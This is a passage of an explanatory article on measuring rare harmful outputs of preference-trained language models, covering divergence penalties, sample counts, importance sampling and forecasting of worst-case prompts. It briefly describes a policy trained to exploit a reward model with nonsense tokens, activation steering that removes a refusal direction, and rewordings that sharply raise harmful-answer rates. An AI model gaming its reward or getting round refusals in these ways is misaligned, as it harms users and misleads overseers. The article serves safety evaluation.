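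They propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

log(average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where the average runs over the policy's own outputs. For the two changes described above, it is 4.6 and 9.2, compared with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.002. In the experiments, policies trained with Rényi penalties had much more stable evaluation scores.

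The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model with strings of tokens that could be nonsense. The attack itself produced heavy-tailed rewards, so they did not need artificial rescaling. However, they used the same penalty weight throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same policies, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

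A forum post on the original result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests capping how much training can multiply the probability of any output. With a cap of 20, a failure that the reference policy produces once in a million outputs could occur at most once in 50,000. A failure that already occurs 1% of the time could still become common, so testing is still needed with either a cap or a Rényi penalty.

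Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting rewards can hide real differences, such as a trading system's largest losses. Capping only the highest scores makes sense for tail risk, because a disaster can still score −200.

Selecting for high scores can backfire even when every tail is light. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores follow two bell curves. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one after roughly

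exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

samples. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, that is about 3,000 samples. A developer who finds that a reward model's scores are light-tailed still has to check whether its highest-scoring outputs are any good.

### How many clean samples are enough

The simplest check is to sample the policy and have a reliable judge look for failures. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so seeing no failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples with no failures, which a person would need about 83 hours to read at ten seconds each. If one sample fails, showing the same thing takes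 about 47,000 samples in total.

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches 40%, the bound becomes 7.5/n and the developer needs 75,000 clean samples.

The rule of three also assumes a fresh prompt for each sample. Suppose a developer draws 100 answers to each of 300 prompts and finds no failures. That is 30,000 clean samples, but a policy that always fails on one prompt in 200 would pass this test 22% of the time. The test shows only that fewer than 1% of prompts (3/300) reliably make the policy fail.

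Sampling each prompt many times still helps find rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested safety-trained models on 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, an automatic judge scored one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge classed as harmful.

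| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gives a harmful one. False alarms matter more as real failures become rarer.

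A few samples can show what a model usually does, but not its tail. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models to state probabilities for choices such as which of 300 airports a traveller would fly to. They repeated each question up to 20 times. The most likely choices usually settled within a few answers, while new unlikely ones kept appearing. In the main experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one answer listed 15–19 destinations and 20 answers together listed 32–43. Once the leading choices had settled, the tail still varied from answer to answer 2.1–2.3 times as much as they did.

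Huang and colleagues point out that some of this gap comes from rescaling small, noisy probabilities. The study also covers stated probabilities over fixed lists, not open-ended text. Open-ended text has far more possible outputs, so its tail is probably even harder to sample.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer samples. The developer samples from a modified model q that fails more often than the policy π, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change:

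estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Here y₁ to y_k are samples from the modified model, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that π can.

Suppose the policy fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the modified model produces the same failures half the time, so each one is 5,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000. If 260 of 500 samples are failures, the estimated failure rate is 260 / (5,000 × 500), or 1.04 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 5 million outputs to be as precise.

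Real savings are much smaller, because a modified model does not make all failures more likely by the same factor. Suppose the policy has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The modified model produces the first kind half the time but the second no more often than before. In 97.5% of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimated total failure rate is about half the true rate. When it does appear, usually once, it has a weight of 1 and the estimate is about 20 times too high. These errors cancel on average, but a developer who runs one test will probably underestimate the failure rate.

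*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds the modified model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. The researchers compare activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it. Removing too much makes the model write things that the policy almost never would, so they also mix in the policy's probabilities at each token, or switch back to the policy after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

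The method matched direct sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also did at least as well as direct sampling for sycophancy and invented facts, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. They excluded requests with no failures from the comparison. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate. For a new kind of failure, such as wrong doses, the developer would need a modified model that produces that failure more often. The second model that RePULSe trains might work for failures to which the reward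 model gives low scores.

The researchers used their estimates to test how much wording matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the model. When one request asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. Direct sampling showed the same general pattern. Within 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the worst rewording of each. A precise failure rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate for other wordings of the same request.

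### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model may receive millions of prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of them from a much smaller test. They start with p, the probability that a given prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the upper tail of these scores often has a simple form:

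log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% begins at p = 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% at p = 1 in 1,000. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, so making the top fraction ten times smaller multiplies −log p by about 0.75. If this pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a p of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

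Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

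The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any prompt would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its answers.

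The total risk across all prompts matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they tested 1,000 prompts.

They acknowledge several limits. The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so it depends on which prompts happen to be in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. They never checked forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new.

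Importance sampling can provide the probabilities needed for the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used its estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, and predicting the worst answer on a new topic would be harder.

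### Where human comparisons still help

Pairwise labels are useful once these methods have found some failures. Comparing two failures is less one-sided than comparing a failure with a good answer. If raters are consistent, a developer could rank 20 failures by severity with a little over 60 comparisons.

Adding a reference case to the ranking lets it measure tail risk. Suppose a developer finds 20 failures in 100,000 outputs, and raters judge five of them at least as bad as an answer that could put someone in hospital. The estimated rate of failures that severe is then 5 in 100,000. Like the earlier test against a barely acceptable answer, this requires only the order of the outputs.

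Developers can also use human labels to check an automatic judge. Experts with time to check facts should read everything the judge flags, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of what it passes, to estimate how many failures it misses. If the judge scores severity, the developer can ask the experts which of two failures is worse and measure how often the judge agrees. Agreement on ordinary pairs is a poor substitute because so few of them contain a failure.

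### Judging a claim about the tail

Anyone who reads that a preference-trained model has a controlled tail can check the claim in four steps.

1. Find out which tail it describes. The claim should name a measure and a percentage, and state whether the calculation pools prompts. CVaR at 10% can look good even if the policy has a serious failure once in 10,000 outputs.
2. Find out who or what scored the outputs. Give little weight to the reward model or cost model that trained the policy. For any other judge, look for its miss rate and false-alarm rate on failures like the ones in question.
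3. Count the independent samples. If there were no failures, divide 3 by the number of samples, then by the share of failures that the judge catches. If the claim relies on importance sampling or a forecast, look for a check against direct samples and see how far it extrapolates.
4. Look at the prompts. They should resemble real use and include rewordings. If the test sampled each prompt several times, divide 3 by the number of prompts to bound the share on which the policy reliably fails.

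Suppose a developer reports a CVaR at 5% of 1.5, from ten answers to each of 200 prompts, with no answer scoring below 1. Even if all 2,000 samples were independent, the policy could still produce a disaster scoring −200 in 0.15% of outputs, which would lower its CVaR to about −4.5. If the judge detects only half of such disasters, the CVaR could be about −10.6. Because only 200 prompts were tested, the policy could also reliably produce such disasters on 1.5% of all prompts, which would make its pooled CVaR about −59.
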